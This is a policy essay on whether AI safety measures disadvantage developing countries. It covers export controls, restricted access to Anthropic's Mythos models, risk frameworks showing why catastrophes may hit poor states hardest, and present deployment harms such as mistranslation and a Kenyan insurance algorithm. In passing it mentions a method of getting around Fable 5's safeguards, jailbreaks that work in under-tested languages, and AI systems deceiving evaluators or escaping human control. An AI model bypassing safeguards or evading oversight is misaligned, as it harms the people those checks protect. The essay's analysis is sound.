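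Disease surveillance is another sensible investment, because a laboratory that detects cholera early would also help in an outbreak that someone engineered using an AI model.

These benefits don't remove the competition for money. A health ministry can spend the same money on evaluating a diagnostic tool or on buying more of them, and both may be worth doing. The World Bank finds that regulators in low-income countries are much more likely than those in rich countries to report that their budgets are too small for their mandate. Wiaterek and Perlo acknowledge the scarcity, but calling the trade-off false understates how hard it is to avoid.

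Competition for funds is strongest over work specific to frontier models, such as testing whether they can help design a pathogen or evade their developers' control. This work takes rare specialists and a lot of computing power, and it does little for a local school or clinic if no disaster occurs. The results are useful everywhere, so a second country gains little by repeating the same test. Zambia would do better to help fund a regional team that can read and question other countries' results. Wiaterek and Perlo make a similar proposal, that bodies such as the African AI council pool scientific talent.

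## Do safety measures keep developing countries out?

A regional testing team can question results only if it has access to the models, and the companies and governments that control them may refuse. This is one form of the concern about gatekeeping that Pakistan raised at the Security Council when it warned that pacing might determine who gets AI.

The charge contains three claims, and each needs its own evidence. Showing that safety measures restrict access requires identifying whom a government or company turned away, and on what grounds. Showing that they protect incumbents requires evidence that leading companies gained customers or lost rivals because of them. Showing that exclusion is the purpose requires further evidence, such as an internal document, a condition unrelated to the stated danger, or a ban that remains after that danger has passed. Restricted access is the easiest to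 prove, but it doesn't establish who benefits or what anyone intended.

### Chips and model weights

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department published a rule on "AI diffusion" that required a licence to export the weights, or trained parameters, of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It also limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy. A Brookings essay on open-access AI notes that none of the eighteen exempt allies was African. Poland and Switzerland were not exempt either, so countries were not left out simply because they were poor.

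The US justified the rule on national security grounds, which covered both safety and rivalry with China. Brookings expected African governments to struggle with the licensing requirements, partly because they are poorly equipped to enforce safeguards against chemical, biological and nuclear threats. This is a safety condition, though a hard one for poor states to meet. The rule also favoured partners whose supply chains did not depend on China, the leading exporter of AI technology to Africa. Countries could not meet that condition by spending more on safety. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, shortly before most of its requirements took effect, so it shows what Washington was prepared to do but is not evidence that African laboratories lost anything.

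A newer American rule, in force since 19 November 2026, targets China directly. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule may also affect poorer countries. The Business Times reported in November that the Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to this computing power. A start-up in Nairobi that builds on Moonshot's free models would then also wait longer for new ones.

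China may also restrict AI exports. According to AsiaOne, its draft of 16 October 2026 lists 23 AI technologies and covers deploying restricted models abroad, but not access through a website, an app or a programming interface. It exempts technology that developers have already published. The commerce ministry says that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim is to prevent misuse. If China adopts the draft, a Kenyan hospital could still use a restricted Chinese model online, but might have to wait for a licence before the developer could install it on the hospital's own servers. The draft would restrict the kind of access that gives a country the most independence, as the American rule on weights did.

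### Who could use Claude Mythos

The best-documented case of a company restricting a model for safety reasons is Anthropic's Claude Mythos. According to Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South's AI Governance Dilemma* (2026), Anthropic decided in early April 2026 not to release Mythos Preview publicly because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. About 50 organisations got access through a defensive programme, Project Glasswing.

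Indian companies soon asked to join. Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026) names One97, Razorpay and Pine Labs, which wanted to test their own systems. The Star's *India's central bank in talks with global regulators* (2026) reports that India's payments authority and a few banks were also seeking early access. These requests don't fit the usual picture of poorer countries wanting AI for growth while richer ones worry about danger, because the payments authority wanted a frontier model out of concern about danger. Some of the caution also came from India. Regulation Asia's *India Bars Banks from Using Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Security Fears* reports a ban on banks using the model.

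Rich countries had the same complaint. Koranyi's *German central bank chief calls for wide access to Anthropic's Mythos* reported that Joachim Nagel, the head of Germany's central bank, wanted all institutions to have access so that competition stayed fair. The Next Web's *Europe’s finance ministers are about to discuss an AI model* found that none of the ministers could use the model they were meeting to discuss. In May, Anthropic planned to brief the Financial Stability Board, a group of financial regulators that includes South Africa, according to TechCentral's *Anthropic to brief financial regulators on Mythos AI risk* (2026). A briefing can warn a central bank about a type of weakness but doesn't let the bank scan its own software.

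The US government slowed wider access to Anthropic's Mythos. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that officials cited security and a shortage of computing power. Anthropic denied the shortage. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) quotes the company's statement, which also listed "America's lead in the AI race" among the priorities it shared with the government. Rivalry was therefore part of the discussion even when the subject was defence against hackers.

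On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. It did not name the countries, but Business Today (2026) repeats a partial list of 14 from the Financial Times, and India is the only developing country on it. TechCrunch, quoted in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, described the countries as "friendly to the U.S." Being friendly to the U.S. can't have been enough, because the Philippines and Kenya also work closely with Washington and neither is on the partial list.

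Anthropic chose partners based on how much damage an attack on them could do. For most partners, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A failure of Rwanda's whole payment system would affect far fewer. The criterion makes sense for preventing the largest attacks, but it puts small countries at a disadvantage, regardless of intent. These countries still get some indirect protection. The first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and when a software company fixes one, customers everywhere can install the update, though this doesn't help with software that a ministry commissioned for itself.

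### The June ban on foreigners

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but stronger safeguards, and is meant for the general public. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in US use of export controls.

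According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details, but the company understood that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. A ban on foreigners is an odd response to that problem, since an American criminal could use the same method. It makes more sense as a measure against military intelligence users in China and Russia, who were the administration's concern according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026).

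Access also returned in order of nationality. On 26 June the government let more than 100 American organisations use Mythos 5 again. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2026), the commerce secretary referred to "certain trusted partners". The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day, but Anthropic was still negotiating over Mythos for its foreign partners (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). In the same weeks, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026).

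The June order explicitly barred foreigners, so exclusion was plainly its purpose. Nothing in the record suggests that it specifically targeted poor countries. A bank in Lagos lost access for the same reason as a bank in Tokyo, though the Japanese bank probably had more experts to rely on instead.

### Access by the end of 2026

Rules for Mythos have since loosened. The current version, Mythos 5.2, is still only for vetted users, but Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* now has three tiers:

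- Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and responding to attacks. Individuals on a paid plan can apply with an identity document, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- Red Team Access, for organisations that test systems by attacking them, requires evidence such as professional accreditation. A small firm can qualify with two certified testers, a year of business registration, public information about its services and proof of recent work.
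- Specialized Access, for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, involves a review with the US government and has no target date.

A Kenyan bank can therefore apply for the tier that Anthropic thinks suits most defenders, but it is less clear whether the bank would be accepted. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons for refusal that include an applicant's legal environment, the risk that access will be diverted to someone else and the risk that a state could compel access. These are reasonable safety grounds, but they will probably count against even careful applicants from countries with weak courts or intrusive security services. Acceptance rates by country would test the claim about access better than speeches at the UN do.

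The table separates the grounds for the main restrictions. The last column is a judgement about how well each restriction fits its stated ground.

| Restriction | Who lost or lacked access | Stated ground | Safety or rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|
| US diffusion rule, January 2025 | Buyers outside 18 allied countries, had it taken effect | National security | Both, with conditions about China |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Everyone outside about 50 organisations | Skill at cyberattacks | Safety |
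| US order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, June 2026 | All foreigners, and in practice everyone | National security | Mostly rivalry |
| China's draft list, October 2026 | Foreign buyers of restricted technology | Partly misuse | Unclear until China publishes the final list |
| US rule on remote computing, November 2026 | Chinese companies, and data centres that serve them | National security | Rivalry |
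| Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | Unvetted users | Misuse in cybersecurity and biology | Safety, with US government review in the top tier |

### Do the restrictions protect the leading companies?

The June cut-off was a poor way to protect American companies, if that was the aim. Anthropic lost sales of its newest products for more than two weeks and warned that the same standard, applied to everyone, would stop nearly all new frontier releases. *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI* (Lo, 2026) argues that the cut-off promoted China's open models to the rest of the world.

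Incumbents may gain more from the standards that follow. Anthropic is drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposal scores each jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easy it is to find. These criteria don't depend on a company's size or nationality, but the companies writing the scale can already afford to meet it. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of staff working on its cyber safeguards, and it and outside testers spent thousands of hours trying to break them. A new company in São Paulo would find such work much harder to pay for.

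That cost matters only if the rule applies to the São Paulo company. A duty on models more capable than today's best would fall on a handful of American and Chinese developers. Extending the same duty to every chatbot would favour those developers over the São Paulo company.

### Price, power and missing machines

Most of what keeps developing countries out would remain even if every safety rule were abolished. Brookings cites a survey of African data scientists on the Zindi platform in which 1% had a graphics processor (GPU) on site and 4% paid for one in the cloud. The other 95% used ordinary laptops or free online tools that restrict usage. Sub-Saharan countries also average 87 blackouts a year, compared with one in North America.

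Brookings also puts the cost of an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, at 75% of annual output per person in Kenya and 22% in South Africa. Those shares are too low for buying the chip outright, since an A100 sold for around $10,000 when new, several times Kenya's output per person. The real barrier is therefore higher than Brookings suggests.

*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) reports that the United States has almost half of the world's data centres and that training a single leading model could cost $1 billion by 2027. That cost, which regulation did not create, keeps nearly every country out of frontier development, including most of Europe.

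Using a restricted model is much cheaper than building one. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives starting prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, scanning 50 million tokens of a bank's code and generating two million tokens of output would cost $480. The bank would then need engineers to confirm and fix what the scan found, which Anthropic regards as the bottleneck even for its large partners.

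### The case for and against open weights

The June order gave supporters of open-weight models their best argument so far. A company that ran Kimi, Moonshot's open model, on its own servers was unaffected, so a copy of the weights is worth more to a government that fears gatekeeping than any promise from an American supplier. Having the weights also let the company inspect the model and test it in Hausa or Bengali without asking permission.

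The Brookings essay is more doubtful, at least about safety research in Africa. It argues that developers still decide alone what to share, and that relying on them deepens the imbalance of power. Sienka Dounia, an African alignment researcher interviewed for the essay, said he met scepticism when he asked for access to models. But the essay's definition of open access includes cloud services and staged releases, which a supplier can withdraw. The argument about dependence is much weaker when a laboratory has already downloaded the weights, though the laboratory still relies on the developer for the next version. The essay's point about electricity and chips applies whether or not the supplier can withdraw access.

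Some of the essay's advice shows how the development-first narrative affects researchers. Money for AI in Africa goes mainly to health, farming and education, so Brookings suggests that safety researchers present their work as protection for those projects. For instance, they might tell the funders of a school tutoring system how misinformation could damage it. This could win grants for work on deployment risk, but a study of whether models deceive their developers would be harder to present this way. The narrative may therefore steer even people who care about frontier risk towards other subjects. Brookings also suggests that Africans offer testing in their own languages in return for access to models, which is a better bargain because developers need the results.

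The objection to open weights is that nobody can take them back. When Anthropic learned of the trick that worked on Fable 5, it trained a new filter that blocks the trick in over 99% of cases. The developer of an open model can publish a safer version, but criminals can keep the old one. This matters a great deal for a model that can break into a power company or help make a pathogen, but hardly at all for most models, which offer little that a search engine doesn't. A government could reasonably want open weights for models that tests show are weak in these areas, and restricted release for the rest.

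In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards. If it was right, restricting such models would delay wider access to their capabilities by perhaps a year.

### Which kinds of licensing and pacing would freeze the ranking

A ceiling on capability would give countries such as Pakistan time to catch up, but other forms of pacing might not. Suppose a leading company's models score 100 on some measure of capability, a Bangalore company's models score 40, and both scores would normally rise by 20% a year. The table shows what their scores would be after five years.

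| Rule | Leader | Bangalore company | Bangalore as a share of the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 249 | 100 | 40% |
| Nobody may improve by more than 10% a year | 161 | 64 | 40% |
| All training stops | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Nobody may exceed 100 | 100 | 100 | 100% |

A general halt or a common speed limit would leave the ranking unchanged and hold back the Indian company's progress. The example makes a ceiling look slightly better than it would be, because followers learn from leaders and might slow down once the leaders stopped. A government worried about gatekeeping still has good reason to prefer a ceiling to a halt.

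Licensing could also keep newcomers out if the regulator issued a fixed number of licences, chose holders by nationality, or licensed only today's leaders. A threshold set in computing operations can disadvantage latecomers too, even though it looks neutral. As chips get cheaper, a threshold that only the richest companies reach now will eventually cover a university in Accra training what is by then an ordinary model. The regulator could avoid this by tying the licence requirement to dangerous capabilities or by raising the threshold regularly.

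Proposals to license AI also come from the Global South. Okolo and Raji describe a Kenyan bill from 2023 that would require licences for AI and robotics, and some critics fear it would hold back innovation. A broad national licence like this could burden Kenyan start-ups more than an international licence limited to frontier models.

Procedure matters as much as the threshold. In its statement on the June order, Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A foreign bank that is denied access to the top tier of Mythos could fairly ask for the same kind of process, including written reasons and an appeal to someone other than the US government or Anthropic.

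### Who is exposed when everyone gets the model

Defenders of restricted release reply that giving everyone access to a dangerous model could hurt poor countries most. Suppose a model finds 100 flaws in software that a German bank and a Malawian ministry both use, and the supplier issues fixes. The bank installs 95 of them, while the ministry, which has one overworked technician, installs 30. If the model then becomes available to everyone, the ministry gains access but has nobody free to use it, and attackers have five unpatched flaws to exploit at the bank and 70 at the ministry.

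This is a good argument for delay only if someone uses the time to help the ministry. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, which organisations everywhere use. It also let business customers run Mythos scans on their own code, but neither measure gives the ministry a second technician. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will probably need the most advanced cyber tools, but as of June about 200 organisations had been offered Mythos Preview.

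The case for restriction is stronger in biology, because no supplier can send out a patch for a new pathogen. Most clinics would lose little, since they don't need help with the most dangerous laboratory methods. A vaccine institute in Dakar might need that help, and would have to convince a company in San Francisco that the institute could be trusted.

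## Would AI catastrophes hit developing countries hardest?

The Malawian ministry with one overworked technician would suffer more than the German bank from the same software flaws. Some researchers think the same is true of AI disasters generally. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, argued that advanced AI would do disproportionate harm in countries with weak institutions, frequent armed conflict and economies built on cheap labour. If they are right, it is a mistake to call concern about frontier AI a luxury, because the poorest governments have the most to fear from it.

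### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Disaster researchers explain harm through three factors. The hazard is the source of danger, such as an earthquake. Exposure is who and what the hazard can reach, such as the people living near the fault. Vulnerability is the weakness that lets the hazard do damage, such as badly built houses. A common shorthand multiplies them:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

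An earthquake in an empty desert does almost no harm because almost nothing is exposed to it. A government that can't control a danger can still reduce the harm it would do. Malawi, for example, can't make frontier models less dangerous, but it can keep paper records and train a second technician.

*Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu et al., February 2026) applies this model to frontier AI. It illustrates the model with the World Health Organization's malaria eradication campaign, which began in 1955 and used much the same strategy everywhere. The campaign succeeded in many regions but failed in Africa, where the hazard was the same but more people were exposed, and health systems were too weak to treat existing cases while the money went to spraying.

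Ireri and colleagues worry that AI developers are making a similar mistake. Developers mostly test their models under rich-country conditions and assume the results apply elsewhere. A model that gives doctors safe advice in a well-staffed hospital might be dangerous in a clinic where nobody is qualified to notice an error.

### What counts as severe harm

The paper calls a harm critical if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs a country 5% of its annual GDP. Hundreds of deaths or grave injuries within weeks would also count. It compares these thresholds with those of companies and American states:

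| Who set the threshold | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Ireri and colleagues | Thousands killed or gravely injured | 5% of a country's GDP |
| Anthropic (2023) | Thousands killed | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI (2025) | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| California | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| New York | At least 100 killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion |

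Kenya's GDP is about $130 billion, so its threshold is $6.5 billion, roughly two-thirds of the country's foreign reserves. For São Tomé and Príncipe, Africa's smallest economy, the threshold is about $41 million. A relative threshold is better for small countries because, under the companies' definitions, an attack could cause damage worth many times São Tomé's annual output without counting as an economic catastrophe.

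The thresholds are inconsistent because the economic one is relative to GDP, while the one for deaths is an absolute number. Two thousand deaths would be nearly 1% of São Tomé's population but a tiny share of Nigeria's. The economic threshold is also high enough to exclude the ransomware attack on Costa Rica, which cost about 2.4% of the country's GDP.

Ireri and colleagues also compare a $200 billion loss in Kenya and in Britain. The loss would be about 150% of Kenya's annual output and 6% of Britain's, and only Britain could get through it by borrowing. Kenya would therefore cope worse with an equal loss. But the comparison leaves out exposure, one of the three factors in their own model. The same attack would rarely cause an equal loss in both countries, because Kenya has much less for an attacker to destroy.

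A severe risk must also pass two tests. The "amplification" test requires that the harm would not have crossed the threshold without frontier AI, and the "suddenness" test requires that it arrive too fast for ordinary institutions to cope. A thousand deaths spread over a decade would count as a social problem of AI, not a severe risk. The tests keep attention on the worst cases, but the amplification test will be hard to apply because investigators often can't tell whether hackers would have succeeded without a model's help.

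Several of the paper's example pathways start from existing weaknesses. Someone might use a model to write incitement tailored to local ethnic divisions, which radio or text messages then carry to people without internet access. An unreliable connection might stop a human supervisor from correcting an AI agent, or a power cut might disable a warning system. A model might refuse to help make a toxic substance when asked in English but comply in a language its developer had barely tested.

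### The main routes to disaster

An engineered disease would be hardest to contain where health systems are already stretched. Sub-Saharan Africa has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, compared with the 4.45 that the World Health Organization considers necessary for universal health coverage. Only 40% of the region's health facilities have reliable electricity. Africa also deals with more than 160 public health emergencies a year, which strains its health workers but gives them practice in responding.

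Covid-19 is a good reason not to predict deaths from such indicators alone. The United States and Italy have far more doctors per person than most African countries, but recorded far more deaths per person. Their populations are older, and many African deaths went unrecorded. A disease that mainly killed young adults could have caused higher death rates in African countries instead.

The size of the hazard is also uncertain. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reports that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and use engineered biological agents, but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood.

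Cyberattacks do the most damage when a whole country relies on one system. Kenyans make a large share of their everyday payments through M-PESA. In July 2023, a cyberattack disrupted eCitizen, the portal for thousands of Kenyan government services, and customers also reported problems with M-PESA. The incident is evidence about Kenya's exposure but not about AI, because the attackers did not need frontier AI. But the hazard from AI is growing quickly. On CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 tasks in which an AI agent must reproduce a known software flaw, the best score rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year, according to the UN Scientific Panel.

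It is harder to judge whether attacks on electricity would hit developing countries hardest. Africa's unreliable grids would probably take longer to restore, but many shops and homes in Lagos have generators, while few in London do. Shops have no similar backup for digital payments, so an attack on payments may be the greater danger for countries that have mostly stopped using cash.

A sudden loss of export work is a different kind of disaster because it does not require an attacker. Abungu and colleagues expect companies in rich countries to automate the IT services and telemarketing that they now buy from the Global South. The Philippines is an obvious example of a country at risk. Its outsourcing industry earned about $38 billion in 2024, or roughly 8% of GDP, so losing a little over three-fifths of that income would cross the 5% threshold. The decline would probably take years, in which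 case it would fail the suddenness test even if it badly hurt the country.

There is no clear case so far of AI suddenly destroying a developing country's export industry. The Panel cites a 15% relative fall in employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and almost no effect in Denmark. It also cites IMF research finding that jobs in emerging and developing economies are less exposed on average. A country whose main service export is call centres could still be highly exposed.

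Concentration of power abroad could leave governments dependent on decisions they can't influence. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China 15%. The Panel warns that dependence gives suppliers "coercive power", because they can withdraw computing support. Yoshua Bengio, quoted in ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*, said "concentrated commercial and geopolitical interests" largely dictate the speed and direction of AI.

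The American order that cut off two Anthropic models in June 2026 showed how quickly access can disappear. But it applied equally to Tokyo and Lagos, and Europe and Japan have to share with everyone else the 10% of computing power that the United States and China don't hold. The risk of losing access therefore divides those two countries from the rest of the world more than it divides rich countries from poor ones. Wealth helps mainly by letting a country pay for an alternative.

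### The same attack on two countries

A made-up example shows how a less exposed country can still lose more. Suppose two countries each produce $100 billion a year, or $274 million a day, and hackers use the same AI model to disable each country's payments system. The loss is:

output per day × days of disruption × share of activity that relies on the system × share of that activity that stops

| | Country A | Country B |
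|---|---|---|
| Activity that relies on the system (exposure) | 80% | 40% |
| Share of that activity that stops (vulnerability) | 20% | 70% |
| Days until repair (vulnerability) | 5 | 30 |
| Output lost, in days | 0.8 | 8.4 |
| Loss | $219 million | $2.3 billion |
| Loss as a share of GDP | 0.2% | 2.3% |

Country B relies on the system half as much but loses about ten times more, because it has fewer backups and slower repairs. Even so, its loss is less than half the 5% threshold. The outage would have to last about 65 days to qualify as severe.

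Country B would lose less than Country A only if less than about 4% of its activity relied on the system. A repair team that restored payments in ten days would cut Country B's loss by two-thirds and let it keep the system.

These numbers are assumptions, and they probably overstate both losses because people would postpone some purchases rather than cancel them. But the gap between the losses depends on things a central bank could measure, such as how long past outages lasted and how many shops could accept another form of payment.

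### The UN Scientific Panel's finding

The Panel's preliminary report of July 2026 is the most authoritative source supporting the claim that AI catastrophes would hit developing countries hardest. It describes the Global South as "disproportionately vulnerable to AI misuse risks" because these countries have less resilience and less capacity to limit the damage. Elsewhere it also cites their reliance on foreign software and gaps in data that make AI perform worse in local conditions.

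The references give these statements weak support. The statement about misuse cites one study, which built a multilingual dataset of stereotypes. The other passage cites an article on "AI colonialism", a study of AI's water use and a report on critical minerals. All four are relevant to how AI affects poorer countries, but none compares the effects of a cyberattack or an epidemic in rich and poor countries.

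The finding is therefore best read as the plausible judgement of 40 experts from every region. The lack of studies partly reflects where researchers work. The Panel says that evidence on AI's effects comes mostly from high-income, English-speaking settings. The Panel also could not assess what AI might do to countries at war, because its mandate excludes military AI.

Some accounts make the finding sound broader than it is. Orembo (2026) writes in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* that the Panel found that AI risks in general fall disproportionately on the Global South. UN News reported that many harms fall hardest on "already disadvantaged populations", but that line comes from a passage about harms such as sexual deepfakes, and these populations include women and children in rich countries too.

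### The case for caring about highly capable AI

Abungu and colleagues made the fullest version of the argument, in December 2024. By "highly capable AI" they mean systems that can do economically valuable work at least as well as people, which they expected within five to ten years. They describe six ways in which such systems could harm people in the Global South:

- Economies that compete on cheap labour could lose their main advantage.
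- Armed groups could get autonomous weapons, better cyberattacks or help with making biological weapons.
- Governments with a history of repression could make surveillance cheap and constant, and courts might be too weak to stop them.
- AI systems could manipulate people who, according to surveys, trust the technology more than people in rich countries do.
- Models trained mostly on Western material could further marginalise other cultures.
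- AI systems could pursue goals that conflict with human welfare, causing mass deaths or even human extinction.

The argument about conflict is the most convincing, because a specific weakness, existing armed conflict, makes the danger worse. Africa had around 31 armed conflicts involving states in 2020. Sceptics reply that militias lack the expertise and computing power to use advanced AI weapons. Abungu and colleagues answer that foreign governments could supply the militias, as several have reportedly supplied drones to the warring sides in Sudan, and that prices are likely to fall.

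Cultural marginalisation may be a serious wrong, but it isn't a catastrophe like thousands of deaths or a sudden economic collapse. Listing them together makes the case that AI catastrophes would hit developing countries hardest look broader than it is.

The paper also explains why developing countries should try to influence frontier AI before it arrives. If a government bans a dangerous online model, people can get round the ban with a virtual private network. The data centres that run the model may be abroad, and regulators have few AI specialists. Abungu and colleagues therefore recommend expert groups on highly capable AI, national policies that address its risks, and coalitions to pressure the leading companies and Western governments.

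The paper overstates how passive regulators had been. It says that no regulator in the Global South was known to have investigated the use of AI in its society, but Brazil had issued an order against Meta over training data five months earlier. Although the order did not concern the use of a finished model, it shows that a large developing country can make a foreign AI company change its behaviour.

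### Objections to the thesis

Richer countries use AI more, so they may have more to lose. This is a good objection when the danger comes from a country's own use of AI, as when a faulty system gives thousands of patients bad advice. It is much weaker for attacks and epidemics, because hackers can use AI against a ministry that has never bought any, and a virus can infect people who have never used AI.

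Slow adoption might also protect poorer countries by giving them time to learn from failures elsewhere. A health ministry that waits two years can avoid a product that has already harmed patients in other countries. But the countries with the fewest doctors may end up depending on AI most heavily. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million project to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics in Rwanda and other African countries, partly to make up for staff shortages. If such a tool fails in a rural clinic, there may be no doctor to take over, as there would be in London, so a country with few AI users can still be very vulnerable. Waiting also means going without AI tools that could help defend against attacks.

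Loss of human control is the hardest case for the thesis. Ireri and colleagues accept that its causes are the same everywhere, because developers use the same mathematics and similar model designs whether a system runs in Lagos or London. African conditions might reveal a hidden flaw sooner, for instance when people use a model in a language it handles poorly, but they would not create a different kind of danger.

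If an AI system escaped control and overwhelmed every government, being rich would not protect a country. Abungu and colleagues call mass deaths in the Global South particularly unjust because rich countries build the technology and get most of the benefits. Their argument is about fairness and would hold even if the deaths were spread evenly. A smaller incident, such as an AI agent damaging a power network before engineers could stop it, would be much like a cyberattack, and slow repairs would again make the harm worse. The claim that developing countries would be hit hardest therefore fits disasters large enough to overwhelm a weak state but not a strong one.

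The most damaging objection is about evidence, because Ireri and colleagues offer a way to organise scenarios but do not estimate how likely any of them is. They recommend that researchers look at how often similar events have happened, or ask AI specialists what models will be able to do and African health or security specialists what would follow. Experts who did better on test questions with known answers would get more weight. These methods can produce useful estimates, but they would still be structured judgements that nobody could check against a record of frontier-AI catastrophes.

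The framework has other gaps, some of which the paper acknowledges. It focuses on AI worsening existing dangers, so it could miss new ones. Choosing 5% of GDP is also debatable.

Better evidence need not be very expensive. The paper puts the possible cost of a project using 50 million output tokens at $6,000 a month, but at its quoted minimum price of $10 per million, they would cost $500. The $6,000 looks more like a yearly figure, excluding input tokens and extra models. Staff and local data would probably cost much more, but some African universities could afford to run tests at these prices.

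### Has the argument moved any government?

There is little public sign that it has. Orembo, who works at Research ICT Africa and sits on the committee developing Kenya's AI policy, reports that in the safety session at the Global Dialogue in July 2026, Pakistan's delegate objected that a small group of countries and companies was writing the safety standards. South Africa wanted frameworks that reflect conditions in developing countries. Costa Rica's science minister said that concentrated AI infrastructure also concentrates the evidence about AI's risks.

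These are complaints about power and capacity. In Orembo's account, none of the three said an AI catastrophe would hit their country hardest, even though Costa Rica could have cited its own ransomware attack. The South Centre had advised the Panel in April to look at AI's impacts, the sharing of its benefits and its governance, where catastrophe would likewise be one subject among many.

The presidents of Kenya and South Africa backed mandatory testing of frontier models two months after Geneva, and Barbados co-hosted a summit on AI safety in November. If AI catastrophes would hit developing countries hardest, all three governments have a good reason to act. But the Nordic call that the two presidents signed mentions unequal access to AI's benefits but not unequal harm, so it is poor evidence that this argument persuaded them.

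Kenya joined the international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024, a month before Abungu and colleagues published, so neither paper can have prompted it to join. Orembo welcomes Kenya's participation but says the country still needs the technical capacity to evaluate imported frontier systems.

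## Civil-society evidence of present harms

In 2024 the Kenyan government began using machine learning to decide how much each household should pay for health insurance. The system overcharged many poor families, in one of the country's best-documented AI harms. It was not imported and was far from the frontier of AI development, and tests for dangerous capabilities would not have detected the overcharging. Many civil-society organisations in the Global South start from such cases and define AI safety by the harms people already suffer.

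### How a model can pass every test and still do harm

Orembo distinguishes most clearly between a system's model risk and the deployment risk of using it in a particular place. She counts discrimination, surveillance, language failures and decisions that nobody can challenge as deployment risks. She calls concerns about frontier models legitimate, but thinks international testing measures model risk and mostly overlooks deployment risk.

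Suppose a developer's tests show that a model refuses to help make a pathogen, can't break into a bank and doesn't deceive its evaluators. A clinic then uses it to translate instructions into a language the tests didn't cover. No nurse there speaks both languages, and the patient has nobody to complain to. The model is now dangerous, though it hasn't changed. According to Orembo, safety rules tend to assume working courts, a strong data protection authority, reliable electricity and an active press. A company's risk report does little good where no journalist reads it and no regulator can act on it.

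The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026) similarly recommends evaluating the whole deployed system, including its tools, environment and users. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Why AI benchmarks miss real world deployment risks* notes that even new safety tests in African languages usually examine the model in isolation.

University of Cape Town's *AI Safety in Africa* (2025) uses a broader definition of AI safety, which covers fairness as well as failure. It includes the question "who bears the brunt of these harms?" and the example of a data centre taking water from a community, which can happen even when the AI works perfectly.

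### Antibiotics and insecticide

Both Orembo and the UN Scientific Panel cite a translation that turned antibiotics into insecticide. The example comes from Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues' *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages* (2025). They used Google Translate to produce 500 translations into Amharic and 500 into Tigrinya, which people speak in Ethiopia and Eritrea. Half the English sentences came from World Health Organization documents and half from a Boston hospital's discharge notes. Native speakers rated the translations, and a doctor who speaks both languages checked the ratings.

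The translations failed to convey the meaning properly for 46.6% of the discharge notes, compared with 38.5% of the general health sentences. "Antibiotic" consistently became "insecticide" in Tigrinya. In Amharic, advice about weaning a patient off a medicine became an aim to "cut off breasts". Nigatu and colleagues tried rewording the English or translating it into Arabic first. Both methods removed some errors but added others, and neither corrected the mistranslation of "antibiotic".

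The researchers deliberately chose sentences with many medical terms and included ones that Google Translate handled badly, so these rates don't describe everyday use. Newer language models have also done better than older translation systems on health texts in less-resourced languages. The study found a serious hazard but did not record any harm to patients.

### Health insurance in Kenya

Kenya's Social Health Authority asks households dozens of questions, such as what kind of toilet they use and whether they own a radio. A model predicts their income from the answers, and the authority sets their annual premium as a share of the predicted income. Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026) describes how reporters rebuilt the model from official information and had academics at three universities review their work.

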